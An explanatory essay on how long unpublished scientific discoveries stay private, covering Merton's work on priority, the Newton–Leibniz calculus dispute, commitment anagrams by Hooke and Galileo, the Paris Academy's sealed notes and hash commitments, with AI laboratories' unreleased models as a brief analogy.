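# Unpublished discoveries and the rivals who forced them into the open

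## What a private lead is and how it ends

A private lead is the advantage of having a result that is not public and that no rival has. The result may be a proof, a newly isolated gas, a theory of how species arise, or a computer program that can do what no other program can. Isaac Newton had calculus for years before he printed it, and Charles Darwin had his theory of natural selection for about two decades before he published it. AI companies also hold results that outsiders have not seen. How long does a private lead last if its holder says nothing?

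The answer depends on two periods that are easy to confuse. The discovery gap runs from the first discoverer's result until a rival independently reaches it. The secret period runs from the first discoverer's result until the discoverer, the rival or anyone else makes it public.

Suppose a dyer in Lyon finds out how to fix a certain blue on cotton in March 1840 and writes the recipe in a notebook. In March 1848 a dyer in Manchester independently finds the same recipe and also keeps it secret, then publishes it in March 1850. The discovery gap is eight years and the secret period is ten. The private lead lasts eight years, because it ends when the Manchester dyer finds the recipe, even though the Lyon dyer has no way of knowing this.

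If the dyer in Lyon had published in 1843, the secret period and the lead would both have been three years. Nobody would have learned the discovery gap, because the dyer in Manchester would have read the recipe before he could find it himself. A lead therefore lasts as long as the secret period or the discovery gap, whichever is shorter. Historians can normally measure a discovery gap only when the secret period was longer, which distorts any average they take from known cases.

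### Priority, and what silence puts at risk

Priority is recognition as the first to have made a discovery. Nobody can own a law of nature, so recognition is a large part of the reward for a discovery. Other scientists give it for work they can read and judge, so it tends to go to the first person to make a result public, and an earlier discoverer who stays silent may get none.

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the best-known account of this reward in his 1957 paper "Priorities in Scientific Discovery". Merton (1963) restated and extended it in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. He argued that science as an institution values originality very highly and rewards it with esteem, but also expects scientists to be humble. Scientists absorb both values, so they badly want priority and are ashamed of wanting it.

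Merton traced two habits to this reward. Scientists keep their early work secret for fear that someone will forestall them, and they rush out premature papers to stake a claim. Secrecy protects a partial result that a scientist can't yet claim, but once the result is complete, every month of delay risks losing the claim to a rival. Merton quotes a complaint from 1828–29 by followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon that the man of science, haunted by the thought of a competitor, had to hide himself and work in haste.

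Discoverers often deny that they care about priority. Ernest Jones, Sigmund Freud's biographer, wrote that Freud was never interested in questions of priority and found them boring, but Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber found more than 150 occasions on which Freud showed an interest in them. Cases like this led Merton to a half-joking rule of thumb that when a biographer says a subject cared nothing for priority, a priority fight is likely to turn up some pages later. The rule is still a good reason to be careful with a discoverer's own explanation of a long silence.

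The risk of staying silent depends on how likely a rival is to make the same discovery, and independent discovery is common. Merton called such cases "multiples" and wrote that there were thousands in the history of science. The sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas had listed about 150 in 1922. Merton argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the problem. He thought others would eventually make even a genius's discoveries, although it would take a number of them to do it. If so, a large body of secret work would have no single discovery gap, because different rivals would reach different parts of it at different dates.

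*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a commentary on Merton's work, notes that he used multiples, discoveries made independently by more than one person, to promote his sociology of science. That sociology explains what scientists do by its role in a social system. Merton acknowledged a weakness in the argument. Historians know who made the same discovery, but they usually don't know how many others worked on the problem and failed, so nobody can say how many competent people must work on a problem to make a solution likely within a given time. Merton wrote that if only one or two are working on it, the discovery may become "anything but inevitable".

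A lead in a field without rivals may therefore last a long time, and its holder may feel no hurry to publish. Freud wrote that in his early years of isolation his publications "could always lag far behind" his knowledge, because there was no doubtful priority to defend.

### How a lead ends

A lead can end when the discoverer publishes voluntarily, is forced to disclose the discovery, or dies before anyone reads the papers. It can also end when the discovery leaks or a rival publishes first. These endings leave very different amounts of evidence.

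When a discoverer publishes voluntarily, the text is dated from its printing. Unless notebooks or letters survive, the length of the secret period before that can only be guessed. Publication also does not always pass the result on. Merton noted that new findings have often appeared in print, gone unnoticed, and entered science only when somebody found them again.

Forced disclosure occurs when the first discoverer publishes because a rival has published or is about to. One of Merton's examples concerns Josef Breuer, a Viennese physician who treated a patient for hysteria in 1881–82 and eventually traced the symptoms to particular past experiences. Breuer's interest then lapsed. Freud wanted the two of them to publish together, and by his account the reluctant Breuer agreed because the French psychologist Pierre Janet had meanwhile anticipated some of his results. Janet's books came out in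 1889 and 1892, and Breuer and Freud's *Studies on Hysteria* in 1895. Measured to the publication of Janet's books, the discovery gap was between seven and eleven years. However, the story comes from Freud, who repeatedly argued with Janet over priority and had a strong motive to give Breuer an early date. Janet had also anticipated only some of the results, so how far he and Breuer had found the same thing is a matter of judgement.

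This ending usually leaves the richest record, because it produces two texts on one subject and often a quarrel, and people in a quarrel collect documents. Merton and Barber examined 264 multiples closely and counted those that led to strenuous conflict over priority:

| Period | Share of multiples with a priority conflict |
|---|---|
| Before 1700 | 92% |
| 18th century | 72% |
| 1800–1850 | 74% |
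| 1850–1900 | 59% |
| 1900–1950 | 33% |

Merton tentatively suggested that as their numbers grew, scientists had come to expect others to make the same discoveries. The earliest figure rests on only 36 cases, and part of the fall in disputes may have a simpler explanation, since a peaceful coincidence in the 1650s was much less likely than a bitter one to leave letters for a sociologist to find.

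The surviving records of leaks tend to be complaints. John Flamsteed, the first Astronomer Royal, gave Newton three large tables of his lunar observations on condition that Newton share them with nobody. According to Flamsteed, Newton gave them straight to Edmond Halley, who printed what he had. Flamsteed called Halley a "lazy and malicious thief", and this anger is a reason to treat his account with caution.

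A discoverer whose rival publishes first can protest, which gives historians a claim to test. If he says nothing, the world dates the discovery from the rival's publication. The English natural philosopher Henry Cavendish established in the early 1770s that electric force falls off with the square of the distance, but he left the result among his papers. Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785. Cavendish lived until 1810 without claiming it, and his earlier discovery became widely known only after the physicist James Clerk Maxwell edited Cavendish's electrical papers for print in 1879.

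Cavendish at least kept his papers. A discoverer who dies without publishing a result leaves a trace only if somebody later finds the papers and understands them. If the heirs burn them, no trace remains, so no one can say how many leads ended that way.

A claim to have known something long ago needs a dated document behind it, because memory is unreliable even when the discoverer is alive and honest. The physiologist Otto Loewi woke one night with the idea for an experiment, ran it before dawn, and showed that nerve impulses are transmitted by chemical means. When he told this story at a congress years later, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea in full eighteen years before that night, which Loewi had entirely forgotten.

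### Degrees of privacy

There are at least four degrees of privacy, and they carry different risks. So far, this report has used "private" only for the notebook in Lyon that nobody else has read.

A discoverer who tells nobody is safe from leaks but has no witnesses, so if a rival publishes, his notebook is the only evidence that he made the discovery first.

Someone who tells friends about an unpublished discovery gains witnesses, but any of them can pass it on. René Descartes begged his friend Marin Mersenne in a letter to tell the philosopher Thomas Hobbes as little as possible about his unpublished opinions, because he suspected Hobbes of wanting to build a reputation at his expense. Adam Smith shared his new ideas more widely, in lectures and conversation. When a friend named Robertson seemed to be using them without acknowledgement, Smith gave a public lecture that listed many of them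 as his own.

Circulating a result in manuscript spreads it wider still. Copies get passed on, and after a few years the discoverer may not know who has read one. Many people can then confirm the date, but a later rival may have seen a copy or talked to someone who had, and the discovery gap is meaningful only if the rival made the discovery independently. Merton added a further difficulty, cryptomnesia, in which a person reads or hears an idea, forgets the source, and later takes the idea for his own. Even an honest rival may therefore be unable to say whether he had help. Freud admitted that he had read so widely when young that he could never be sure his ideas were new.

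In the remaining degree of secrecy, the discoverer uses the result openly but withholds the method. Suppose the dyer in Lyon sells his blue cotton in every market in France and shows the recipe to no one. Everyone can now see that such a blue is possible, and his rivals know what to aim for and can buy the cloth to analyze it. The recipe is still a private lead but the existence of the blue is not, so a description of this kind of lead has to specify which result is secret. The dyer also earns money from his secret while he keeps it, unlike a mathematician with a theorem in a drawer, and that income can be worth more than the credit he gives up.

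Three more terms come up in the cases from artificial intelligence. An AI laboratory is a company or research institute that builds AI systems. Its main product is a trained model, a computer program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called parameters. An automatic procedure adjusts these numbers little by little as the program works through enormous quantities of text or other data. A laboratory releases a model when it makes the model available to the public, usually through a website or a paid connection to which customers send requests, and sometimes by offering the parameters for download.

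Before a release, the model's abilities may be known only to the laboratory's staff and the people they let in. The model is then most like a result that a discoverer has shared with friends, though hundreds of people may know about it. Once the laboratory releases the model through a website, it is like the blue cotton, because anyone can see what it does but the laboratory can still keep secret how it was made.

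## Newton's unpublished calculus and Leibniz

Calculus is a general method for finding the slope of a curve at a point and the area beneath the curve. Before 1660 mathematicians had solved many special cases of both problems. Isaac Newton and the German philosopher and lawyer Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz each found rules that covered a wide range of curves, and each used the fact that the two problems are the reverse of one another. Newton found his rules before Leibniz did, but Leibniz published first.

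Newton kept the calculus secret for about eighteen years, and the secrecy ended because Leibniz published. The decade people often cite is roughly the gap between Newton's discovery and Leibniz's. Newton's own full account appeared some twenty years after Leibniz's publication.

### Newton's manuscripts, 1665–1671

Newton began this work as a Cambridge student. Drawing on D. T. Whiteside's eight-volume edition of Newton's mathematical papers, Guicciardini (2016) divides it into three steps in *A brief introduction to the mathematical work of Isaac Newton*. In the winter of 1664–65 Newton found the binomial theorem, which turns an expression such as the square root of 1 + x into an infinite sum of powers of x. He extended a pattern from known cases, checked that the results were correct, and seems to have known that he had no proof. He then worked out a procedure for finding the slopes of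 curves, probably with help from the lectures of Isaac Barrow, the Cambridge professor of mathematics. In 1665 he wrote a proof that finding slopes and finding areas are inverse operations.

Several mathematicians, including Barrow, had proved versions of this last result. Newton's advance was to use it to find areas. He had a fixed procedure for finding slopes, so he could apply it to one curve after another, write the results in a table, and read the table backwards whenever he wanted an area.

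Newton called a changing quantity a fluent and its rate of change a fluxion. The Newton Project, Oxford's online edition of his papers, has transcribed a late draft in which he cites a paper of 13 November 1665 that explains the method with examples and a demonstration. A year after that paper, he drew his notes together in the short treatise now known as *The October 1666 Tract on Fluxions*.

In 1668 Nicolaus Mercator published a book with a series for logarithms that Newton had already found. John Collins, an amateur mathematician in London who helped get mathematical books printed, sent Barrow a copy. In July 1669 Barrow sent Collins a short manuscript by Newton, *De analysi*. Cardona (2000), in *The Newton-Leibniz Priority Dispute*, writes that Barrow sent it without Newton's knowledge, while Guicciardini writes that Barrow asked Newton to write it so that other mathematicians could see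 it. Collins copied the manuscript and probably told correspondents in Britain and on the Continent about it.

*De analysi* shows how to find areas and lengths with infinite series, and it closes with a proof of the inverse relation between slopes and areas. Newton left out the binomial theorem and got his series by long division and root extraction, which were safer. His longer treatise, *De methodis*, gave the method in full, with two long tables of areas. Guicciardini dates it to 1671, though Newton told Collins in May 1672 that he had not finished it. Guicciardini thinks it would have changed the history of mathematics if it had appeared in the 1670s. It was first printed in 1736, nine years after Newton's death, in John Colson's English translation, *The method of fluxions and infinite series*.

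### One area in two notations

The area under the curve y = x² from 0 to x is x³/3, so the area up to x = 3 is 9. Newton and Leibniz could both get this result by showing that x³/3 grows at the rate x², the height of the curve at x.

Newton imagined an upright line of height y that moves to the right and sweeps out the area as it goes. He wrote ẋ for the speed at which x grows and ż for the speed at which the area grows. (The dots date from the 1690s, and he used other symbols earlier.) Let o be an infinitely short time. In that time x grows by ẋo and the area grows by żo. Put the new values into z = x³/3:

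z + żo = (x + ẋo)³/3 = x³/3 + x²ẋo + xẋ²o² + ẋ³o³/3

Take away z on the left and x³/3 on the right, which are equal, and divide by o:

ż = x²ẋ + xẋ²o + ẋ³o²/3

Because o is infinitely small, Newton dropped the terms that still contain it. That leaves ż = x²ẋ, so the area grows x² times as fast as x does. In the picture, the sliver that the moving line adds in time o is a rectangle of height y and width ẋo, so the area under any curve grows y times as fast as x does. The two rates agree when y = x², so the area under that curve is x³/3.

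Leibniz left time out and worked with small differences. He wrote dx for a tiny increase in x and dz for the increase in area that goes with it. The same expansion gives dz = x²dx, once he drops the terms that contain dx multiplied by itself. He then treated the area as a sum of thin rectangles, each of height x² and width dx, and wrote the sum with a long S for the Latin *summa*:

∫x² dx = x³/3

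Taking sums undoes taking differences. Anyone who knows that the difference of x³/3 is x²dx can write down the area at once.

Leibniz's dx corresponds to Newton's ẋo, and their arguments share a weakness because each man treats the quantity as nonzero at one step and as zero at the next. Newton admitted that his method was "shortly explained rather than accurately demonstrated", and Cardona notes that a proper justification took another hundred years.

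### Leibniz's discovery and publication

Leibniz arrived in Paris in 1672 on a diplomatic mission, knowing little mathematics. A visit to London the next year convinced him that he did not know enough, and he went back to Paris to study under the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens. *The Birth of Calculus*, Kollerstrom's openly pro-Leibniz history, dates Leibniz's first notes on the calculus to 25–29 October 1675. The long S (∫) appears in the notes of 29 October.

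In 1676 Henry Oldenburg, the secretary of the Royal Society, and Collins persuaded Newton to write to Leibniz. In his first letter, in June, Newton explained the binomial theorem and infinite series. In his second, in October, he wrote more about series and hid the basis of the method of fluxions in an anagram. In his covering note, *Letter from Newton to Henry Oldenburg, dated 24 October 1676*, he said he hoped he would not have to write about the subject again.

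Leibniz replied in June 1677 and openly described his own method, including dx and dy and the inverse relation between slopes and areas. Rupert Hall, whose *Philosophers at War* (1980) is a history of the quarrel, judged that this letter contained more basic calculus than Newton made public before 1704. So by the summer of 1677 Newton had good reason to think that his lead was over, but he still did not publish, and Leibniz waited another seven years to publish his own work.

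Leibniz published *Nova methodus* in 1684 in *Acta Eruditorum*, a German journal he had helped to found. The paper stated the rules for differentials, including those for products and quotients, without deriving any of them. Even his allies Jacob and Johann Bernoulli called it an enigma rather than an explanation. He published a second paper, on integral calculus, in 1686.

Newton's work came out in pieces. The Oxford mathematician John Wallis printed a paraphrase of the 1676 letters in 1685 and a brief account of fluxions in 1693. Newton finally published a full treatise, *De quadratura*, as an appendix to his *Opticks* in 1704.

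| Interval | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery gap | Newton's papers, 1665–66 | Leibniz's notes, 1675 | 9–10 years |
| Secret period | Newton's papers, 1665–66 | Leibniz's paper, 1684 | 18–19 years |
| Newton's further delay | Leibniz's paper, 1684 | *De quadratura*, 1704 | 20 years |

These figures are for the calculus as a whole, and Newton lost parts of his lead sooner. Mercator had the logarithm series by 1668. By 1670 the Scottish mathematician James Gregory had also arrived at infinite series, though he may have had some help, because Collins had sent him one of Newton's series for the circle that March without explaining it.

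### Why Newton did not publish

Newton was reluctant to publish even before anyone had attacked him in print. In February 1670 he let Collins publish his solution to an annuity problem on condition that his name was left off. *It would perhaps increase my acquaintance, the thing which I chiefly study* (Miskatonic University Press, 2009) quotes the letter, in which Newton wrote that he could not see what was "desirable in public esteem". Over the same months he nearly let Collins print *De analysi*, but then backed out.

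The dispute over Newton's optics made this worse. In February 1672 he published a paper on light and colours that claimed certainty for its theory, and Robert Hooke, a leading member of the Royal Society, attacked it. By May Newton had withdrawn his optical lectures from publication. In *Letter from Newton to John Collins, dated 25 May 1672*, he wrote that he would not enjoy his "former serene liberty" until he had finished with the press. Decades later he gave the same reason for his silence about the calculus. According to his drafts, he was preparing in 1671 to publish the theory of colours together with the method of series and fluxions, but gave up both for the sake of quiet.

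Newton wrote those drafts in the middle of a priority fight, when an innocent reason for the delay was useful to him. The letter of 1672 gives them some support, but in it he also says that he might still finish his treatise on series and print it with an algebra textbook. The optics dispute can't explain why he refused Collins in 1670, and it seems to have strengthened a reluctance he already had.

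The state of the book trade mattered less. The Great Fire of London in 1666 had left the trade depressed, and in July 1671 Collins reported that the bookseller Pitts did not yet want to print the algebra textbook. It might well have been hard to find a printer for a long and difficult work like *De methodis*. But *De analysi* was short and cheap to print, and Collins had offered to issue it with some of Barrow's works.

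Guicciardini gives more weight to Newton's dissatisfaction with the foundations. Newton had told his Cambridge students that mathematics could make the study of nature certain, but his own best mathematics relied on guessed patterns and on quantities he treated as zero when convenient. Critics had already attacked Wallis for similar methods. During the 1670s Newton also came to prefer the geometry of the ancient Greeks. In 1694 he told the mathematician David Gregory, James's nephew, that algebra was useful for discovery but "entirely unfit to consign to writing and commit to posterity".

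This mostly fits what Newton was willing to do. He sent results by letter and let a few people read his manuscripts, but kept them out of print, where they would be taken as his considered work. However, he did let Wallis print some of the letters, and Guicciardini himself warns that Newton's approach to publication was "far from coherent" and had no single cause.

Newton also had little sense that he was competing with anyone. Collins told him in July 1671 that James Gregory had dropped his plans to publish on series after hearing of Newton's earlier work. Collins saw "no great reason to overhasten the publication of your thoughts" and promised to tell Newton if anyone started something similar. He was right about the mathematicians he knew. Leibniz, then twenty-five and in the service of a German baron, had not yet learned advanced mathematics. Collins's advice helps explain Newton's calm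 in 1671, but Newton could not have relied on it after he read Leibniz's letter of 1677.

### What Leibniz saw in London

In October 1676, Leibniz left Paris for a post in Hanover and travelled through London. There Collins showed him *De analysi* without asking Newton. Leibniz took thirteen pages of notes on its infinite series and, according to Cardona, none on the calculus.

Newton later stressed the importance of Leibniz's second visit to London, writing in one draft that nobody had proved that Leibniz had the method before that visit. His argument was plausible on the evidence then in print. Leibniz had read Newton's manuscript and letters, published nothing on the method until eight years later, and then did not mention Newton.

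Twentieth-century historians found the answer in Leibniz's own unpublished papers, where the notation and the rules appear in 1675, a year before the visit. Guicciardini calls this an established fact. It also explains why Leibniz copied the series into his London notes, since he already had the calculus but the series were new to him.

Cardona places Leibniz's general rule for the differential of xⁿ in the autumn of 1676, the season of his London visit, which is awkward for this account. But René-François de Sluse, a canon of Liège, had published a rule for tangents to any polynomial curve in 1673, so Leibniz did not need Newton's manuscript to get that far. Historians also disagree about whether a reader could have extracted the calculus from *De analysi*. Hall found many "mathematical treasures" in Newton's second letter, but no explanation of fluxions and no example of their use.

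Newton did tell Leibniz that he had a powerful general method. Such a hint can greatly help someone who is still searching, but Leibniz had already found his own method when it reached him.

Leibniz's silence about Newton in 1684 is harder to defend. Newton's biographer Richard Westfall thought nothing could clear Leibniz of the charge of failing to mention their correspondence. Kollerstrom replies that the letters dealt with series and that Leibniz owed them nothing for his differential rules. Kollerstrom may be right, but Leibniz still didn't tell his readers that Newton claimed to have similar methods.

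### From Fatio's accusation to the Royal Society's report

Newton and Leibniz stayed polite for years. Newton acknowledged in the first edition of the *Principia* (1687), his book on motion and gravity, that Leibniz had told him of a method that hardly differed from his own except in words and symbols. In 1693 he wrote to Leibniz that he valued friends more highly than mathematical discoveries.

Rivals pushed Newton to write and eventually forced him to publish, but this took twenty years. In the mid-1680s David Gregory published his uncle's results on series, and Newton drafted two replies but printed neither. Sonar's *Der Prioritätsstreit zwischen Leibniz und Newton* describes how another exchange with Gregory led Newton to begin *De quadratura* in 1691. His admirers knew of the treatise by the end of that year. One of them, the young Swiss mathematician Nicolas Fatio de Duillier, told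 Huygens that Newton was reluctant to face the trouble that publication would bring, and Newton left the work unfinished. He published a shortened version in 1704 with an explanation, quoted by the Edward Worth Library, that opened with his 1676 letter to Leibniz.

By then others had begun the dispute. Fatio had told Huygens privately in 1691 that Newton was beyond question the first author of the differential calculus and that Leibniz had got the idea from Newton's letters, and in 1699 Fatio made the accusation in print. Leibniz answered mildly that learned men should not quarrel like fishwives. But in 1705 he anonymously reviewed the *Opticks* and compared Newton's use of fluxions to the work of Honoré Fabri, who had a reputation for taking over other people's methods under new names. Leibniz denied that he meant to accuse Newton of plagiarism, but readers could see the implication.

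In 1708 John Keill, a minor mathematician, called Leibniz a plagiarist in the Royal Society's journal. Leibniz, a member of the Society, demanded that it protect him from the "empty and unjust braying" of an upstart. The Society appointed a committee to examine the old letters and papers. Newton, the Society's president, secretly led the committee and, according to Kollerstrom, wrote its report himself.

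The report, the *Commercium epistolicum*, appeared in the winter of 1712–13. It printed *De analysi* and a selection of correspondence, named Newton the "first inventor", and declared the two methods identical apart from "the Name and Mode of Notation". It also strongly suggested that Keill had been right. In 1715 Newton, who had judged the dispute despite being a party to it, published a long anonymous account of the report in the Society's journal, which stated that "Second inventors have no right".

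The drafts show how much this mattered to him. One account from his side, in The Newton Project's transcription, calls the *Commercium* "matter of fact & uncapable of an answer". Another, *History of the Method of Fluxions*, runs to almost 24,000 words. Politics made the quarrel worse, because Leibniz served the Hanoverian ruler who became King George I of Great Britain in 1714, and Newton's political allies did not want Leibniz in London.

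Newton's conduct was indefensible, but the manuscripts confirm the committee's finding that he had the calculus first. Historians rejected its charge against Leibniz after reading papers that the committee had never seen.

### What the silence cost

Newton lost the chance to decide how other people would do calculus. After 1684 Leibniz recruited a small group of younger mathematicians, including the Bernoulli brothers, who used his notation to solve many problems and published the results in the new journals. When the Marquis de l'Hôpital wrote the first textbook on the subject in 1696, he found almost no English work to quote. According to Sonar, even the first English book on the differential calculus, by John Craig in 1685, followed Leibniz. Wallis warned Newton that his fluxions were circulating on the Continent under the name of Leibniz's *calculus differentialis*.

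Newton's circle had nothing comparable to offer a learner. In *David Gregory's Methodus fluxionum*, Guicciardini (2021) identifies a manuscript from 1694, ten years after Leibniz's paper, as the first systematic account of fluxions by anyone except Newton. Newton also lost credit for particular results. A draft of his *De quadratura* contains the general series expansion now called the Taylor series, after Brook Taylor, who rediscovered it some twenty years later.

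Newton's notation might have lost out to Leibniz's even if Newton had published earlier. Leibniz's symbols reduced hard problems to routine steps, and he worked to win converts, while Newton showed little interest in doing so. But if *De methodis* had been printed in the early 1670s, it would have reached Leibniz just as he was learning mathematics, and he would probably have built on it and cited it.

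Newton kept his claim to priority because he had dated papers and other people had seen some of them. Kollerstrom objects that an invention has to be a public act, so work kept private doesn't count. That is a fair rule for deciding who made calculus public, but it doesn't change who found it first. Newton also had some luck. When he needed to prove what he had known in 1669, the best evidence was a copy of *De analysi* made by Collins, which had passed to the mathematician William Jones with the rest of Collins's papers in 1708.

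## Anagrams and sealed notes that claimed a discovery without revealing it

Newton could prove what he had known in 1669 because Collins had copied a manuscript and the copy survived. Few discoverers can count on such a copy. Someone who wants to keep a result private and still claim it later needs evidence that he already knows it, and that evidence must not reveal the result to his rivals in the meantime.

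A record that claims a discovery without revealing it is a commitment device. Cryptographers require such a device to be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out the content until the author reveals it, and binding, meaning that the author can't change the content afterwards. A printed article is binding but reveals the discovery, while a page kept in the discoverer's own desk is hiding but can be replaced. The record also has to leave the author's hands, because rivals have no reason to take his word for its date.

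### Hooke's fourteen letters and Newton's eighty

Seventeenth-century discoverers usually used an anagram. They wrote the result as a short Latin sentence, rearranged its letters, and sent them out or printed them. In *A description of helioscopes, and some other instruments* (1676), Hooke announced a "true theory of elasticity or springiness" and gave it as ceiiinosssttuv. Two years later he published the solution, "ut tensio, sic vis" ("as the extension, so the force"). A spring stretched twice as far pulls back twice as hard, a relation physicists now call Hooke's law.

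A reader can check the solution by crossing off the letters of each word in turn:

| Word | Letters left over |
|---|---|
| (start) | c e i i i n o s s s t t u v |
| ut | c e i i i n o s s s t v |
| tensio | c i i s s v |
| sic | i s v |
| vis | none |

According to Hachette Learning's *Robert Hooke*, the anagram let Hooke stake his claim and gave him time to verify the law without drawing a rival's attention to it. The fourteen letters can be arranged in about 1.2 billion different orders, too many for anyone to try them all. But Hooke had printed the subject above the letters, so anyone who already suspected that force grows in proportion to stretch could write the guess in Latin and check whether the letters matched. The anagram therefore hid the law least well from the people closest to finding it, though they would still have needed Hooke's exact wording.

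Historians usually date Hooke's discovery to 1660. The anagram can't support that date, because it shows only what he knew in 1676.

Newton's anagram, in his letter of October 1676 for Leibniz, was a plain tally of letters. Purdue University gives it as 6a 2c d æ 13e 2f 7i 3l 9n 4o 4q 2r 4s 9t 12v x, where 6a stands for six a's and 12v covers both u and v, which Latin writers treated as one letter. The eighty letters make up this sentence, which Wallis later printed:

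*Data æquatione quotcunque fluentes quantitates involvente, fluxiones invenire; et vice versa.*

In English, "given an equation involving any number of fluent quantities, to find the fluxions", or rates of change, "and vice versa".

Nobody could have unscrambled the anagram's eighty letters, and the sentence they spelled would have taught Leibniz nothing, because it names a problem and leaves out the method. Leibniz had found his own method a year earlier. He could learn more from what Newton wrote openly around the anagram. In the translation in Futility Closet's *Anagram* (2024), Newton says that the hidden foundation has also helped him simplify the theory of finding areas.

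Newton's 1676 anagram proved little. It showed that he had stated the two problems of the calculus and seen that they were related, but someone without a general method could have done the same. His dated manuscripts were much better evidence that he had one.

Anagrams are also easy to miscopy. Futility Closet prints Newton's with eight t's instead of nine, so his sentence no longer matches it. MacTutor's *Robert Hooke*, a page of quotations on a history of mathematics site, prints Hooke's anagram with only twelve letters.

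### Kepler's wrong answer

In July 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to sit between two smaller companions. He sent the astronomer Johannes Kepler and others a jumble of 37 letters, which (Roughly) Daily prints in full:

SMAISMRMILMEPOETALEUMIBUNENUGTTAUIRAS

Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagram. He already believed that Mars must have two moons, because the Earth had one and Galileo had just found four around Jupiter, which made a progression of 1, 2, 4. MathPages' *Galileo's Anagrams and the Moons of Mars* describes how, after much effort, he got the letters to read "Salve umbistineum geminatum Martia proles", roughly "hail, double knob, children of Mars". Galileo's own sentence was "Altissimum planetam tergeminum observavi", "I have observed the highest planet to be threefold", referring to Saturn, the most distant planet then known.

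Kepler's solution to Galileo's anagram used the right letters but described the wrong discovery. MathPages states that the solution is one letter out, but in Newton's style of tally, with u and v counted as one letter, Kepler's sentence and Galileo's both come to 4a b 4e g 4i 2l 5m 2n o p 2r 3s 3t 4v.

So the anagram barely committed Galileo to a particular claim. If another astronomer had announced two moons of Mars in 1611, Galileo could have produced Kepler's sentence, pointed to the letters he had sent out the year before, and claimed the discovery. (Asaph Hall did find two moons of Mars in 1877.) Longer anagrams make this problem worse because their letters can form more sentences, while very short ones commit their author more firmly but are easier to guess.

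Galileo's next anagram, "Haec immatura a me jam frustra leguntur oy", was a Latin sentence meaning roughly that he had tried this too early and in vain, with an o and a y left over. On 1 January 1611 he rearranged it into "Cynthiae figuras aemulatur mater amorum", "the mother of loves imitates the shapes of Cynthia". He meant that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which was strong evidence that it circles the Sun.

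The Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens discovered a moon of Saturn, now called Titan, on 25 March 1655. He also used an anagram, sending a few correspondents a verse by Ovid about bringing distant stars closer to our eyes, followed by surplus letters. The solution, as translated in isstracker.pl's *Huygens Discovers Luna Saturni* (2005), is "A moon revolves around Saturn in 16 days and 4 hours", a period close to the modern figure. KNAW's *Huygens and Titan, Saturn's moon* (2012), from the Dutch academy of sciences, explains that the anagram protected his claim while he continued observing.

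When Huygens published his discovery of Saturn's moon in March 1656, he included another anagram for a bolder idea, that a ring surrounds the planet. According to KNAW, he hid the idea because he was not yet sure of it. An author who turns out to be wrong can leave his anagram unexplained, and nobody will know what the mistake was. Huygens was right, and the ring explained the two companions Galileo had seen beside Saturn. Galileo's own anagram had secured his claim to that observation, although he had misunderstood what he saw.

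### The sealed notes of the Paris Academy

A sealed envelope left with someone else avoids most of these problems, because it can hold the whole argument in the author's own words. In 1697 the Marquis de l'Hôpital used one when Johann Bernoulli challenged mathematicians to find the curve down which a body slides from one point to another in the shortest time. L'Hôpital gave his sealed solution to the secretary of the Paris Academy of Sciences on 16 March and opened it on 13 April. In 1701 Bernoulli sent the Academy a sealed packet with solutions to problems set by his brother Jacob, and asked that it stay shut until Jacob's solutions had appeared. The brothers were bitter rivals, and the seal made it hard for either to accuse the other of copying.

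The Académie des sciences' *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004) says that *plis cachetés*, or sealed notes, are meant to establish the date of a discovery without publishing it. A *Pour la Science* article (2013) by two members of the commission that opens the notes dates the regular series from 1735. Anyone could sign and seal a note and deposit it with the Academy's permanent secretary. The author could later take it back, and either the author or the author's heirs could ask the Academy to open it. Many notes stayed shut, so in 1976 the Academy set up the commission to open them once they were a hundred years old. Authors have to trust the Academy's staff not to read the notes, and everyone else has to trust the staff not to let authors change them.

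Antoine Lavoisier, then a young chemist at the Academy, deposited a sealed note there in November 1772. He had found that sulphur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn, which he attributed to the air they absorb. He suspected that metals gain weight when strongly heated for the same reason. He wrote that he was depositing the note because it was hard not to let something slip to friends that might put them on the right track. The Academy opened it the following May. The note protected only what it contained, and because Lavoisier did not yet know which part of the air was responsible, it gave him no claim to oxygen, which he later helped discover.

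Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, filled notebooks at the front with work on how a particle moves under random knocks. He sent the work to the Academy in a sealed note in February 1940 and died that June, aged twenty-five. The Academy opened the note in 2000, with his brother's permission.

Ordinary calculus breaks down on Doeblin's problem. Leibniz could drop every term in which dx multiplied itself, but a random path is so jagged that the squares of its steps add up to something that can't be ignored. If x follows the standard model of such a path, known as Brownian motion, and dt is a tiny interval of time, then

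d(x²) = 2x dx + dt

Ordinary calculus would give only 2x dx. The Japanese mathematician Kiyosi Itô developed the general rule, now called Itô's formula, and a new kind of integral for random paths in papers that began to appear in 1942. Doeblin's note contains a version of the formula. He derived it differently, by treating the random part of the motion as Brownian motion on a clock that speeds up and slows down, and he had no equivalent of Itô's integral. Doeblin reached this part of the theory a few years before Itô, but his note stayed secret for sixty years. Mathematicians now honour him as a forerunner.

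Most deposits did much less for their authors. The Academy received more than 18,000 notes between 1735 and 2012, and depositors asked to open or withdraw only a small fraction of them. Pour la Science suggests that a note mattered to its author only if a rival claimed the result before he had published it. Louis Pasteur deposited four and never had any opened. He hurriedly wrote the last in July 1869 "to rule out any debate over priority". He had read an Austrian paper on a silkworm disease six days earlier, and the note could not give him priority over results already in that paper.

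A sealed note could establish the date of a claim even if the claim was false. In 1903 the physicist René Blondlot, of Nancy, announced a new radiation that he called N-rays. He published fourteen short papers on it in two years, and for four of them he had already deposited a sealed note with a similar title. The American physicist Robert Wood then visited his laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work. Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays, which did not exist.

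Inventors also hoped the notes would protect them commercially. A French law of 1844 ended that hope. If someone else applied for a patent before the Academy opened a note, the note did not count as evidence that its author had come first.

### Hashes

Today a discoverer can use a cryptographic hash function instead of relying on the Academy. This public procedure turns a computer file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but if a full stop is added to the sentence, it begins ef537f25.

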